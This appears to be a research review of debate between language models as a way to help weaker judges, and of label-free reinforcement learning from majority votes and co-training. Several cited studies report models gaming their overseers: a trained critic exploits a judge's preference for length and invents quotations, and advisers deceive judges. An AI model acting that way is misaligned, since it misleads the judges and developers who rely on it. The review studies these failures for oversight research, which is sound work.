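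Debate beat the vote of five copies, but that vote used only a sixth of the tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi first used the results of smaller pools of voters to estimate how a larger pool would have done. Debate was ahead by 7.3 points or by 3.5, depending on the method, and the smaller lead could be due to chance. The vote of thirty samples, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran later, is a better comparison because it used nearly as many tokens as the debate. Its accuracy was only 1%. More votes made the result worse because each view favours the decoy.

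Debate had a 17-point lead over this vote, but the copies that debated were still less accurate than random guessing. The placebo debate, with its messages about other candidates' scores, also did better than the real one. Debate's lead therefore doesn't show that the copies combined their evidence. Although the placebo messages contained nothing useful about the question, a copy that had chosen the decoy along with all four of its peers abandoned it 63% of the time after reading them, compared with 4.4% after reading real messages. Debate may have beaten the vote partly because discussion sometimes led a copy to drop its first choice, whether or not it had learned anything relevant.

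The transcripts suggest a more basic failure to pool information. In only 6% of the debates did every copy mention all of its private criteria. In 79% of the first-round answers that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined, the copy chose the decoy, so the messages mostly gave the others more reasons to choose it too. The model could compare the candidates when it had the full scores, as the 92.5% shows, but in the debates it failed to ask for the missing facts, share its own or combine them.

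The co-trained web-page classifiers could succeed by exchanging only labels because each view alone predicted the answer better than chance. In the hidden-profile test, each view alone suggests a wrong answer, so exchanging only answers spreads the error. The debaters have to exchange the evidence behind their answers. Their different views gave them information worth sharing, but they also needed to recognize which information the others lacked.

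DeepSeek-R1 14B, a model trained to reason at length, did no better. In an exploratory run with 50 questions, it chose correctly every time when it had all the evidence, but never when five copies debated with partial evidence. About 94% of the text it produced was private reasoning that the other copies didn't receive, so they got few of the details they needed.

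## Experiments in which a judge decides the debate

In most experiments on judged debate, researchers take a question with a known answer, tell one debater to defend the correct answer and the other to defend a wrong one, and ask a judge to decide who is right. The judge can't easily settle the question alone, because the researchers either withhold the text the question is about or choose a judge less skilled than the debaters. For comparison, judges also answer questions under an arrangement called consultancy, in which they hear a single adviser who defends the correct answer half the time and a wrong one the other half.

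### The first results, from 2023 and 2024

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with questions about science fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters were people, most of them from a university debating team. They had the whole story and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser. Advisers who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, so better debaters might have raised the judges' accuracy after debates.

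The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 argued instead of people. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing one adviser. GPT-4 quoted far less of the story than people did, and it lied unconvincingly. Judges were right 87% of the time when it advised them to choose a wrong answer, but 74% when it advised them to choose the correct one.

Khan and colleagues (2024) had stronger language models debate the same kind of question and found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. But the single adviser they compared debate with was too easy to beat. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) note in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the judge agreed with the strongest advisers over 90% of the time. If an adviser is right half the time, a judge that agrees with it that often can be right at most 60% of the time.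 Michael made the same criticism in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tried debate on mathematics, programming, logic and images. They got similar results on reading questions, but when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the judge did not consistently do better with debate than without help.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes these three studies as finding that judges do better with debate than with an adviser assigned the wrong answer half the time. In practice, a model would recommend its own answer, which could be right more often. If the model were right on 90% of questions, a judge who always accepted its answer would do better than the judges of the human debates.

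Arnesen and colleagues trained copies of a small Llama 3 model to debate each other about stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could not see. Training rewarded each debater for raising the judge's confidence in its side. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, while training single advisers in the same way produced no such gain.

Arnesen and colleagues also added a stronger comparison, in which the judge read cases from two advisers who had not seen each other's. Averaged over the stages of training, judges were right 77% of the time with debate, 75% with the two separate advisers and 68% with one. One-round debates, which leave no room for replies, worked as well as two-round debates. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing a case for each answer. They found little evidence that the judge used the refutations, although the theoretical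 case for debate depends on them.

### The correct answer always has a defender

In the standard design of all four studies, one debater had to argue for the correct answer, so the judge always heard a case for it. If two copies of a model could choose their own answers, they would sometimes choose the same wrong one, and neither would argue for the correct answer.

The 80/20 mix shows how much this can matter. Two copies that answer freely are both right on 46% of questions, disagree on 32% and are both wrong on 22%. Suppose the judge accepts any answer they agree on and picks the correct side in 84% of their disagreements, as in the human debates. The final answer is then right on

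46% + 0.84 × 32% = 73% of questions.

An experiment that assigned the answers would give a result of 84% with the same judge and debaters, because it would supply the correct answer on the 22% of questions where neither copy would have proposed it.

Such an experiment may well include questions that the debaters would get wrong on their own. But its instructions tell one copy to defend the correct answer, and the overall accuracy combines these questions with the rest. Kenton and colleagues also tried an "open" version in which the first debater chose its answer and the second had to oppose it. With two possible answers, one debater still always defends the correct one, because if the first chooses the wrong answer, the second has to argue for the right one.

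These experiments also put the information gap between the debaters and the judge, while co-training needs one between the debaters. The judge can learn from the debaters because only they have read the story. But both have read the same story, so neither has evidence that the other lacks, unlike the debaters in the hidden-profile test. If the judge learns from them, that doesn't show that they could teach each other.

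### Biases that judges have in common

Even when one side defends the correct answer, the judge may prefer the other side for bad reasons. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with debates that language models wrote about four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit people's attachment to the first information they receive (anchoring), include logical fallacies, use professional-sounding jargon, or run longer. Each of 369 participants read one debate, but not the story, and judged which suspect was guilty.

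The rewriting shifted decisions towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was distinguishable from zero on its own. A typical attempt at manipulation might have less effect, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language models towards the rewritten side and moved none away. However, a debater trained to win might discover more effective techniques.

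The average shift shows that the participants tended to move in the same direction, and adding judges doesn't cancel a shared bias. Suppose each judge picks the culprit 55% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of 101 judges would then be right about 84% of the time. If rewriting the innocent suspect's accuser lowered each judge's chance of picking the culprit by 8.6 points, to 46.4%, the majority would be right only about 23% of the time.

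The experiment can't show how evenly the effect was spread across people or debates, since each participant judged one debate and only about five people judged each rewritten debate. People who correctly identified the rewritten side did choose it less often than the others, 48% of the time compared with 63%, but only 30% identified it.

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any rewriting. Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But each story always used the same order, with the culprit's accuser first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference may come from the stories. The two figures average 52%, barely better than guessing between two suspects. Accuracy was this low partly because Liu and colleagues paired the culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers of each story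 suspected most.

Judges also bring prior beliefs to a debate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that this bias can lead human evaluators into systematic errors. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten little-known scientific and technical topics and recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended a true statement and another defended a false one. The researchers told each copy to keep to its assigned position, because models trained to be truthful might drift towards the same one.

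Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Judges who heard a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started low. With about a hundred judges per condition, its final accuracy isn't clearly above the adviser group's or the 50% expected from guessing. In an earlier study with human judges, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), accuracy on claims about COVID-19 also rose with debate, from 63.2% to 70.1%, and fell with one adviser, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

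Language models gained less as judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be due to chance. Three other commercial models showed no clear change. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A debate can therefore make a judge worse even when one side defends the truth in every round.

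Carro and colleagues also tested whether more judges would help. Votes by small groups of people were right 62.5% of the time after the debate, hardly more than the 61.3% for individual judges. The researchers also used panels of language models, which allow a rare direct comparison between copies of one model and a mix of models, though as judges rather than debaters. They told some panel members to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one, then let them discuss the debate. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven drawn from several models, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

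Among the copies, members of a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while members of a wrong minority switched to the correct answer 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, respectively. Members of the mixed panels also had different personas in their prompts and started out more accurate, so differences between the models may not fully explain the difference in results.

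### When debaters choose their own answers

A few studies let the debaters decide what to argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) compared chosen positions with assigned ones on subjective questions, and its title states the main finding. Those questions have no correct answers, but if the finding also holds for factual questions, a debater assigned a correct answer it doesn't believe would be at a disadvantage. Letting debaters choose doesn't guarantee honest or accurate arguments. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), where models debate images that the judge can't see, warns that a model can follow the rules while defending its own answer and still be plainly wrong.

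Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, study a setup closer to the problem of shared errors. One instance of a model writes a solution to a programming or logic problem. A second instance, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. If the critic makes the same mistake, it can endorse the wrong solution, and the judge then receives no objection.

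Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, was 7 to 16 points higher than with a single adviser that had also chosen its own answer. The judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, without rejecting noticeably more of the correct ones. Debate didn't help in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it. With gpt-oss models, for example, the judge checked the solution in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

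A copy of a model can catch many errors that it might have made itself. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems alone, but when they judged solutions as critics, they were right 76% to 91% of the time. For example, a model that solves 70 of 100 problems and assesses 85 of 100 solutions correctly would object to at least half of the 30 wrong ones, even if all 15 of its mistakes were endorsements of wrong solutions. But most of the critics' mistakes were endorsements of wrong solutions, as we would expect if the two copies shared errors. Elasky and colleagues didn't test a critic from an unrelated model, so we can't tell how many of those endorsements came from shared weights and how many from the difficulty of the problems.

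In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one Gemini model plays both the solver and the critic, and a weaker Gemini model votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour and the critic's is the rest, so the critic can't gain by agreeing with the solver. The critic doesn't have to supply the correct answer. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, a small benefit in absolute terms.

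When *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* set no word limit, the critic won almost every debate with long replies that exploited the judge's preference for length. With a limit, the debates stayed balanced. When the researchers weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply partly offset the damage. The researchers also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The critic improved only slowly, even though it could learn to recognize correct solutions, so finding an error and getting a judge to accept it are evidently separate skills.

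Arcadia Alignment, a research organisation, studied critics without training them in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). The researchers picked 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved less than 60% of the time. The model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers selected the ones that a weaker judge rated highest. On programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the chosen solutions less accurate, but showing the judge a critique prevented this. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear difference. Critiques and replies helped more than giving the solver extra tokens to think on programming problems and puzzles, but extra thinking worked better on formal proofs.

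| Study | Judge's disadvantage | Difference between debaters | What they argue | Correct answer always defended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Can't read the story | Different people, or copies of GPT-4 | Assigned | Yes |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Can't read the story | None (copies) | Assigned | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Hasn't read the story | None in their evidence | Assigned | Yes |
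| Carro and colleagues | Less knowledge or skill | None (copies) | Assigned | Yes |
| Elasky and colleagues | Less skill | None (copies) | Own solution; critic may agree | No |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Less skill | None (copies) | Own solution; critic attacks | No |
| Arcadia Alignment | Less skill | None (copies) | Own solution; critic responds | No |

### An experiment that would test shared errors

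None of these studies compares pairing a model with a copy of itself to pairing it with an unrelated model, on questions that the model usually gets wrong. Arcadia Alignment used difficult problems and freely written solutions, but reported no debates between different models. The Gemini researchers briefly tried critics that hadn't trained alongside the solver, but they did no better than having no critic. That result doesn't isolate the effect of shared weights, because those critics also missed the joint training.

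A direct test would first sample a model many times on questions with reliable answers and keep the questions it usually gets wrong. Two debaters would then each choose their own answer to these questions, without seeing the correct one. In one condition, both debaters would be copies of that model. In another, the second debater would be an unrelated model of similar overall accuracy. The same judge would be used throughout and would come from a third model family, since a judge may accept mistakes that it shares with a debater.

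In the 80/20 mix, each copy answers the misleading questions correctly 20% of the time. With the same judge, who picks the correct side in 84% of disagreements, a pair of copies would end with the right answer on 31% of these questions. An unrelated model with the same overall accuracy, but misled by a different set of questions, would be right on 62% of the questions that mislead the copies. A pair made up of one copy and this model would end with the right answer on 60% of them.

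Much of that difference comes from how the questions were chosen, because almost any other model will look good on questions chosen because the first model fails them. The researchers would therefore also need a random sample and a set of questions that the second model usually gets wrong. Over all questions in this example, copies would reach 73% and the mixed pair 78%. The experiment would need more than a thousand questions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

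If the second debater can choose which answer to defend, the experiment can't show whether a copy is unable to find an error it shares with the first debater or just has no reason to look for it. Two further conditions, one with copies and one with unrelated models, would require the second debater to attack the first one's answer, whatever it believed. If copies then exposed as many wrong answers as unrelated models did, without persuading the judge to reject more correct ones, judged debate could work even when the debaters' answers are strongly correlated. If copies exposed fewer, opposing goals would not fully make up for the debaters' shared weights.

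Every condition should use the same number of tokens, and in one of them the judge should work alone. Someone would also have to check the answer key by hand, because questions that a good model keeps getting "wrong" are more likely than others to have a faulty key. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a later report on the programming and logic experiments, describes abandoning three data sets because their answers were too unreliable.

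## Training models on answers they agree on

Label-free reinforcement learning rewards a model for matching model-generated answers instead of known correct ones. In its most common form, the model being trained generates those answers itself, so the method resembles self-training more than co-training.

### How a majority vote becomes a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on test questions without access to the correct answers. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning. Each step works as follows:

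1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. A program takes the most common final answer as the label.
3. Each answer that matches the label earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
4. An update to the weights makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.

The next step uses the updated model, so the labels can improve as the model does. The update follows a standard algorithm called GRPO, which scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the average for that question. If all the answers to a question earn the same reward, that question has no effect on the update.

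Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to the result of training on the correct answers to the same problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Training also made models' answers more accurate than their own earlier votes. On one set of competition problems, a smaller model's single answers after training were more than 20 points more accurate than a vote of 16 answers had been before training. The rewards just make the most common answer to a question more common, so this gain would be hard to explain if training on a question affected only the answers to that question. Practice on some questions must have improved the answers to others.

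Some of what carried over was probably a better way of answering rather than new mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 but 36.3% of the medium ones, so difficulty can't have been its main obstacle. After training on the easiest problems, it solved 71.2% of them, and its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Many of the early responses may have hit the 3,072-token limit before reaching an answer.

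### Right rewards from wrong labels

On AIME 2024, only 37% of the first labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". A wrong answer should get no reward, and it gets none if it differs from the label, even when the label is also wrong.

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times. It gives the correct answer 10 times, the wrong answer 36 on 17 attempts, and 73 other wrong answers once each. The most common answer, 36, becomes the label. The 73 other wrong answers rightly earn no reward, so 73% of the rewards are correct.

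But the model still learns the wrong answer, because after the GRPO adjustment each 36 scores +2.2 and every other answer, including the correct one, scores −0.45. Suppose later rounds raise 36's share to 80%, while the correct answer stays at 10% and other wrong answers make up the rest. Only 10% of the rewards are then right, namely those given to the other wrong answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and its share of the vote grows. It proposes checking answers with an outside tool before rewarding them.

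### Gains followed by collapse

The scattered answers that protect a model early in training disappear as it becomes more consistent. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this while training Qwen3-1.7B with majority-vote rewards. The share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to about 80%, while the accuracy of the labels stayed at around 70%.

In longer runs the model itself can get worse. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 models on majority labels and saw accuracy rise, then drop sharply. The labels had been getting less accurate before the drop. When the researchers used the answer key to leave out every question with a wrong label, accuracy stayed stable. This is good evidence that the wrong labels caused the collapse, rather than general training instability.

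One response is to train only on questions where the vote is decisive. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, kept a question only if its most common answer had a moderate share of the vote and a clear lead over the runner-up. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) also sets a strict standard for rewarding an answer, and adds penalties to rule out unlikely ones. Such rules remove doubtful labels, but they still accept a wrong answer that clearly wins the vote. Pan and colleagues found that discarding questions with weak majorities improved the labels at first, but the advantage disappeared as the model's answers became more uniform.

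Developers do not yet have a theory for determining in advance which labels to trust. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the lack of a formal account as an obstacle to designing these methods.

### Training on the results of debates

If discussion makes the majority answer more accurate, that answer should also be a better training label. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small model answer a question, read each other's solutions and revise once. They then trained the model to favour whole solutions that ended with the majority's answer over solutions that didn't. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on MATH problems rose from 22.9% to 46.0% for a single answer and from 32.8% to 59.7% for the vote after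 a debate.

Labels from debates worked about as well as true labels. When Samanta and colleagues trained this model with GRPO, its debates scored 44.8% on MATH with debate labels and 48.6% with true labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 84.2% with debate labels and 83.2% with true labels.

Imperfect labels can match perfect ones partly because of lucky hits, where both kinds of label produce the same reward, and partly because both penalize a response that never reaches an answer. The models had only 256 tokens per response, and in GSM8K debates, the share of responses from a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model with no readable answer fell from 13.8% before training to 0.6% after. On GPQA, which normally offers four options, the same model scored 0.5% before training, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Training on three sets of mathematics problems raised its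 score by 16.3 points to 16.8%, which Samanta and colleagues count as generalization to science. But that is still worse than guessing, so much of the gain may just reflect more readable answers. They report that improvements also appeared without the token limit, and they attribute most of the gains to better reasoning.

Using the same type of preference training, they found that debate labels produced larger gains than labels from a single round of votes for all four models on both MATH and GSM8K. But the debate version also included the other copies' solutions in the training text, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the advantage came from better labels.

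It is also unclear whether training added correct answers or made existing ones more frequent. The share of MATH problems for which at least one of twenty samples was right rose by up to 22.4 points. Training could cause such a rise without adding new answers, because twenty samples miss many answers a model can already produce. If a model gives the correct answer 1% of the time, twenty samples include it in 18% of cases. If training raises that frequency to 10%, they include it in 88%. To tell the difference, researchers would need far more samples from the untrained model, without a tight token limit.

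*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses the loss of variety. Some copies of the model learn to write first answers and others learn to revise them, and each trains on whichever of its own responses match the debate's majority answer. The copies therefore develop different weights, which helps them keep improving over several rounds. But when the majority is wrong, all the copies still learn from the same wrong answer.

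### Two views from one model

Another way to get variety is to reword the question. In one version of *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model answers both an original question and a reworded one, and the majority answer to each wording is the label for the other. *Self-Harmony* (2025) has the model do the rewording, then combines each answer's vote shares under the two wordings with a harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low. Suppose a wrong answer gets 70% of the votes under one wording and 10% under the other, while the correct answer gets 30% and 45%. The wrong answer has the higher simple average, 40% against 37.5%, but the correct answer has the higher harmonic mean, 36% against 17.5%.

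Rewording a problem can expose a mistake that depends on a particular phrase, but it can't correct a misunderstanding of the subject. One training problem is to count the vertical asymptotes of a graph, and a reworded version presents the same function as the temperature of a chemical reaction. A model that wrongly assigns one asymptote to every quadratic denominator will get both versions wrong.

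Pan and colleagues instead gave one model two roles. As solver, the model answers a question 32 times, and the most common answer becomes a provisional label. As checker, it examines up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer, and the question stays in training only if most of those solutions pass. To train the checker, the method treats solutions with the most common answer as correct and a solution with the least common answer as incorrect.

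This can work because popular answers are right more often than rare ones, so the checker learns from labels that are better than chance. During training, the share of wrong solutions that the checker caught rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it rejected only about 5% of correct ones. If 70% of the provisional labels are right, filtering them at those final rates raises that share to 82%. In the experiment, label accuracy rose further, to 88%, as the solver improved too. First answers were 2.7 to 3.8 points more accurate than with majority-vote training, on average across the three models.

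About half of the wrong solutions still passed the checker, which caught only about 40% of the popular wrong ones. The solver and the checker share weights, so a false belief about mathematics affects both. Training can strengthen that belief, because popular wrong solutions are labelled correct in the checker's training data.

### Two models that label for each other

The closest language-model equivalent to co-training uses two models with separate weights. In *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), each model answers a question several times, usually twelve, and its majority answer becomes the label for the other model. Each model earns rewards for matching the label it receives, and GRPO updates the two separately. The models exchange only these labels, so neither reads the other's reasoning. With three models, each one provides labels for the next in a ring.

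In the main experiments, two pairs of models trained on mathematics problems without answers: Qwen2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B. In Co-RL+, the fullest version of the method, one model in each pair received reworded problems. The table gives average accuracy over seven tests of mathematics, programming and science.

| Model | Before training | Own majority vote (TTRL) | Co-rewarding | Co-RL+ | True labels |
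|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 45.6% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 41.8% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 55.8% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 46.6% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Co-RL+ improved the models by 3.0 to 7.9 points, but training a model on its own votes gave most of that gain. Co-RL+ beat the best label-free alternative, which in one case is not in the table, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. The Co-rewarding column shows a version that takes its labels from a slowly updated copy of the model instead of reworded questions. Co-RL+ also beat training on true labels, which is a reason for caution because correct labels should be at least as good for training. Differences of a point or two may reflect chance variation between training runs, or effects on programming and science that have little to do with label quality.

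The clearer benefit was stability. When the models trained on their own majority votes, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy collapsed late in training and Llama-3.1-8B's declined steadily. With Co-RL, both finished about 22 points higher on MATH-500. In the full results for Co-RL+, the gaps on the same test are only 2.0 and 4.6 points, apparently because the majority-vote scores there were taken before the decline. A developer without labelled questions might not know when to stop training to avoid that decline.

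Co-RL trains two models together, so Yang and colleagues also trained both models of each pair separately on their own votes, to match the compute. When they combined the answers of each pair, the Co-RL pairs scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher than the separately trained pairs. Individual models benefited unevenly. On three mathematics tests, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 59.9% after training with Qwen and 49.8% after training alone. Qwen2.5-3B, the stronger of the two, averaged 65.9% after training with Llama and 65.6% after training alone.

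### What the equations predict

Yang and colleagues analysed how the chance of a correct answer changes during training. Let p be this chance for one question, K the number of samples (an odd number), C the number of correct ones among them, and η the learning rate. All wrong answers count as a single answer. For a model that trains on its own majority vote,

dp/dt = η p(1 − p) · E[ sign(C − K/2) · √(C(K − C)) / K ].

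The square root is largest when the samples are evenly split and zero when they are all right or all wrong. The sign is positive if the majority is right. For model A training on labels from model B,

dp_A/dt = η p_A(1 − p_A) · (2V(p_B) − 1) · E[ √(C_A(K − C_A)) / K ],

where V(p_B) is the chance that B's majority vote is right. The expectation splits into two factors here because A's samples and B's label are independent once the question and both sets of weights are fixed. This is independence given the question, which doesn't rule out shared errors.

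With three samples per question, the equations simplify to

alone: dp/dt = √2 η p²(1 − p)² · (2p − 1)

together: dp_A/dt = √2 η p_A²(1 − p_A)² · (2V(p_B) − 1), with V(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

A model that trains alone therefore moves towards whichever answer it already prefers. If p starts above one half, it approaches 1, and if it starts below one half, it approaches 0. Yang and colleagues proved that two models that train together at the same learning rate both become always right if p_A + p_B starts above 1 and always wrong if it starts below 1.

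When both models favour the wrong answer, their accuracies sum to less than 1 and neither can correct the other. Suppose A is right 30% of the time and B 40%. A majority vote over three answers is right in 22% of cases for A and 35% for B, so each model receives mostly wrong labels from the other and both get worse. At the start, B declines nearly three times as fast as it would alone, because A's labels are wrong more often than its own.

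Joint training makes a difference when one model favours the right answer and the other the wrong one. In an example from *Co-RL*, model A is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, and model B has the opposite strengths. Each model would end up right on half of the questions if trained alone, but they would be right on all of them if trained together, because their chances of being right on each question add up to more than 1 (0.9 + 0.2).

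Changing the figures slightly, to 80% and 10%, reverses the result. Each model trained alone would still end up right on half of the questions, but the two trained together would be wrong on all of them. Yang and colleagues emphasize that joint training doubles the range of starting points from which both models end up right, from a quarter of all combinations to half. It also doubles the range from which both end up wrong. Cross-labelling helps only if the model that is right tends to be more consistent than the model that is wrong.

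In the 80/20 mix, two copies would end up right on 70% of questions, the same as if each had trained alone. Two models misled by different questions are on the boundary for 60% of questions, because their chances of being right, 0.8 and 0.2, add up to 1. If each model were right 85% of the time on the questions that don't mislead it, they would end up right on every question, but at 75% they would end up right on only 40%.

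Treating all wrong answers as one makes the prediction too pessimistic for questions with many possible answers. Suppose A usually answers 36 and B usually answers 48, both wrong. If A never answers 48, none of its answers match B's label, so all its rewards are zero and its weights don't change. But if both usually answer 36, both are rewarded for that mistake. The equations also leave out how progress on one question affects others in real training.

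### Error overlap and agreement during training

Before training, Yang and colleagues compared pairs of models on 500 mathematics problems, using one answer from each model per problem. They measured overlap with Cohen's κ, which is close to the error correlation when two models have similar accuracy.

| Pair | κ | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B and a copy | 0.56 | 22.0% | 37.4% | 4.4% |
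| Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 24.2% | 36.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 31.2% | 37.0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and a copy | 0.58 | 19.0% | 25.4% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | 0.51 | 24.2% | 30.2% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 29.4% | 28.6% | 1.8% |

A partner from another family lowered κ and the number of identical wrong answers, but not the number of problems that both models failed. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama failed the same 28.6% of problems, more than Qwen and its own copy did, because Llama was weaker at mathematics. Identical wrong answers are the ones that cross-labelling reinforces. Their counts are small, and fell from 22 problems to 12 for the smaller Qwen model and from 26 to 9 for the larger. A different family didn't always help, since MiniCPM3-4B gave the same wrong answer as Qwen2.5-3B on 4.4% of problems, as often as Qwen's own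 copy did.

During training, pairs of models from the same family soon agreed on most questions, while pairs from different families continued to disagree more. By the end, the majority answers of two separately trained copies matched on 79.8% of questions, compared with 68.4% for models from different families and 60.4% with reworded problems. Average accuracy rose as agreement fell across these three setups. This doesn't prove that disagreement caused the gains, because agreement can fall for reasons unrelated to useful variety, such as a weaker partner, and reworded problems also give a model new training material.

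Separately trained copies did better on average than models that trained on their own votes, even though the equations predict no benefit. Copies start with the same p on every question, so they should end up where a single model would. But random sampling gives each copy slightly different labels, so their weights drift apart, and by the end the copies agreed only about 80% of the time. These differences may have been enough to interrupt some of the feedback that reinforces mistakes.

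The partner doesn't have to be stronger. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 50.4% to 57.4% when it trained with Qwen2.5-3B, and to 58.2% with Llama-3.1-8B. Llama was the weaker partner on MATH-500, so its different errors may have made up for its lower accuracy. That would fit Goel and colleagues' evidence that a less similar teacher can pass on complementary knowledge.

### Labels that predict one another

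Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, chose labels for a whole set of questions together instead of voting on each one. Their method looks for labels that a model can predict from one another. For each question, it shows the model all the other questions with their current labels and measures how probable the model finds the label in place. The score for the set is

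α × (sum of the log-probabilities) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two terms. Two different answers to the same arithmetic problem would contradict each other if both had the label "correct". The search starts from a few random labels, then adds and changes labels to raise the score, occasionally accepting a lower one to avoid getting stuck.

On tasks such as judging mathematical solutions and spotting common misconceptions, models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on true labels. The method needs no independent views, because it measures how well all the labels fit a single pattern. The model must already know that pattern. When the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance at finding it.

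Labels can also predict one another well and contain no contradictions when they follow a consistent but mistaken theory that the model has learned. The good results on misconceptions suggest that truth was the easier pattern to predict there, but it may not be for questions that people can't check.

### Buying a few true labels

A developer who can get correct answers for only some training questions has to choose which questions to label. Wang and colleagues tested using true labels for 20% of the questions. Choosing those questions at random and using majority labels for the rest brought no clear benefit. Qwen3-8B averaged 35.5% on six mathematics tests, compared with 36.5% with no true labels and 44.6% with true labels for every question. The wrong labels among the other 80% still harmed training. Training on only the randomly chosen 20% worked better than including the questions with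 majority labels.

True labels are most useful on questions where they would change the update most. Suppose five of eight answers are 36, which is wrong, and three are correct. With 36 as the label, GRPO scores each 36 at +0.77 and each correct answer at −1.29. The true label reverses every sign. If none of the eight answers had been correct, the true label would reward none of them, which would prevent a harmful update but wouldn't teach the model the answer.

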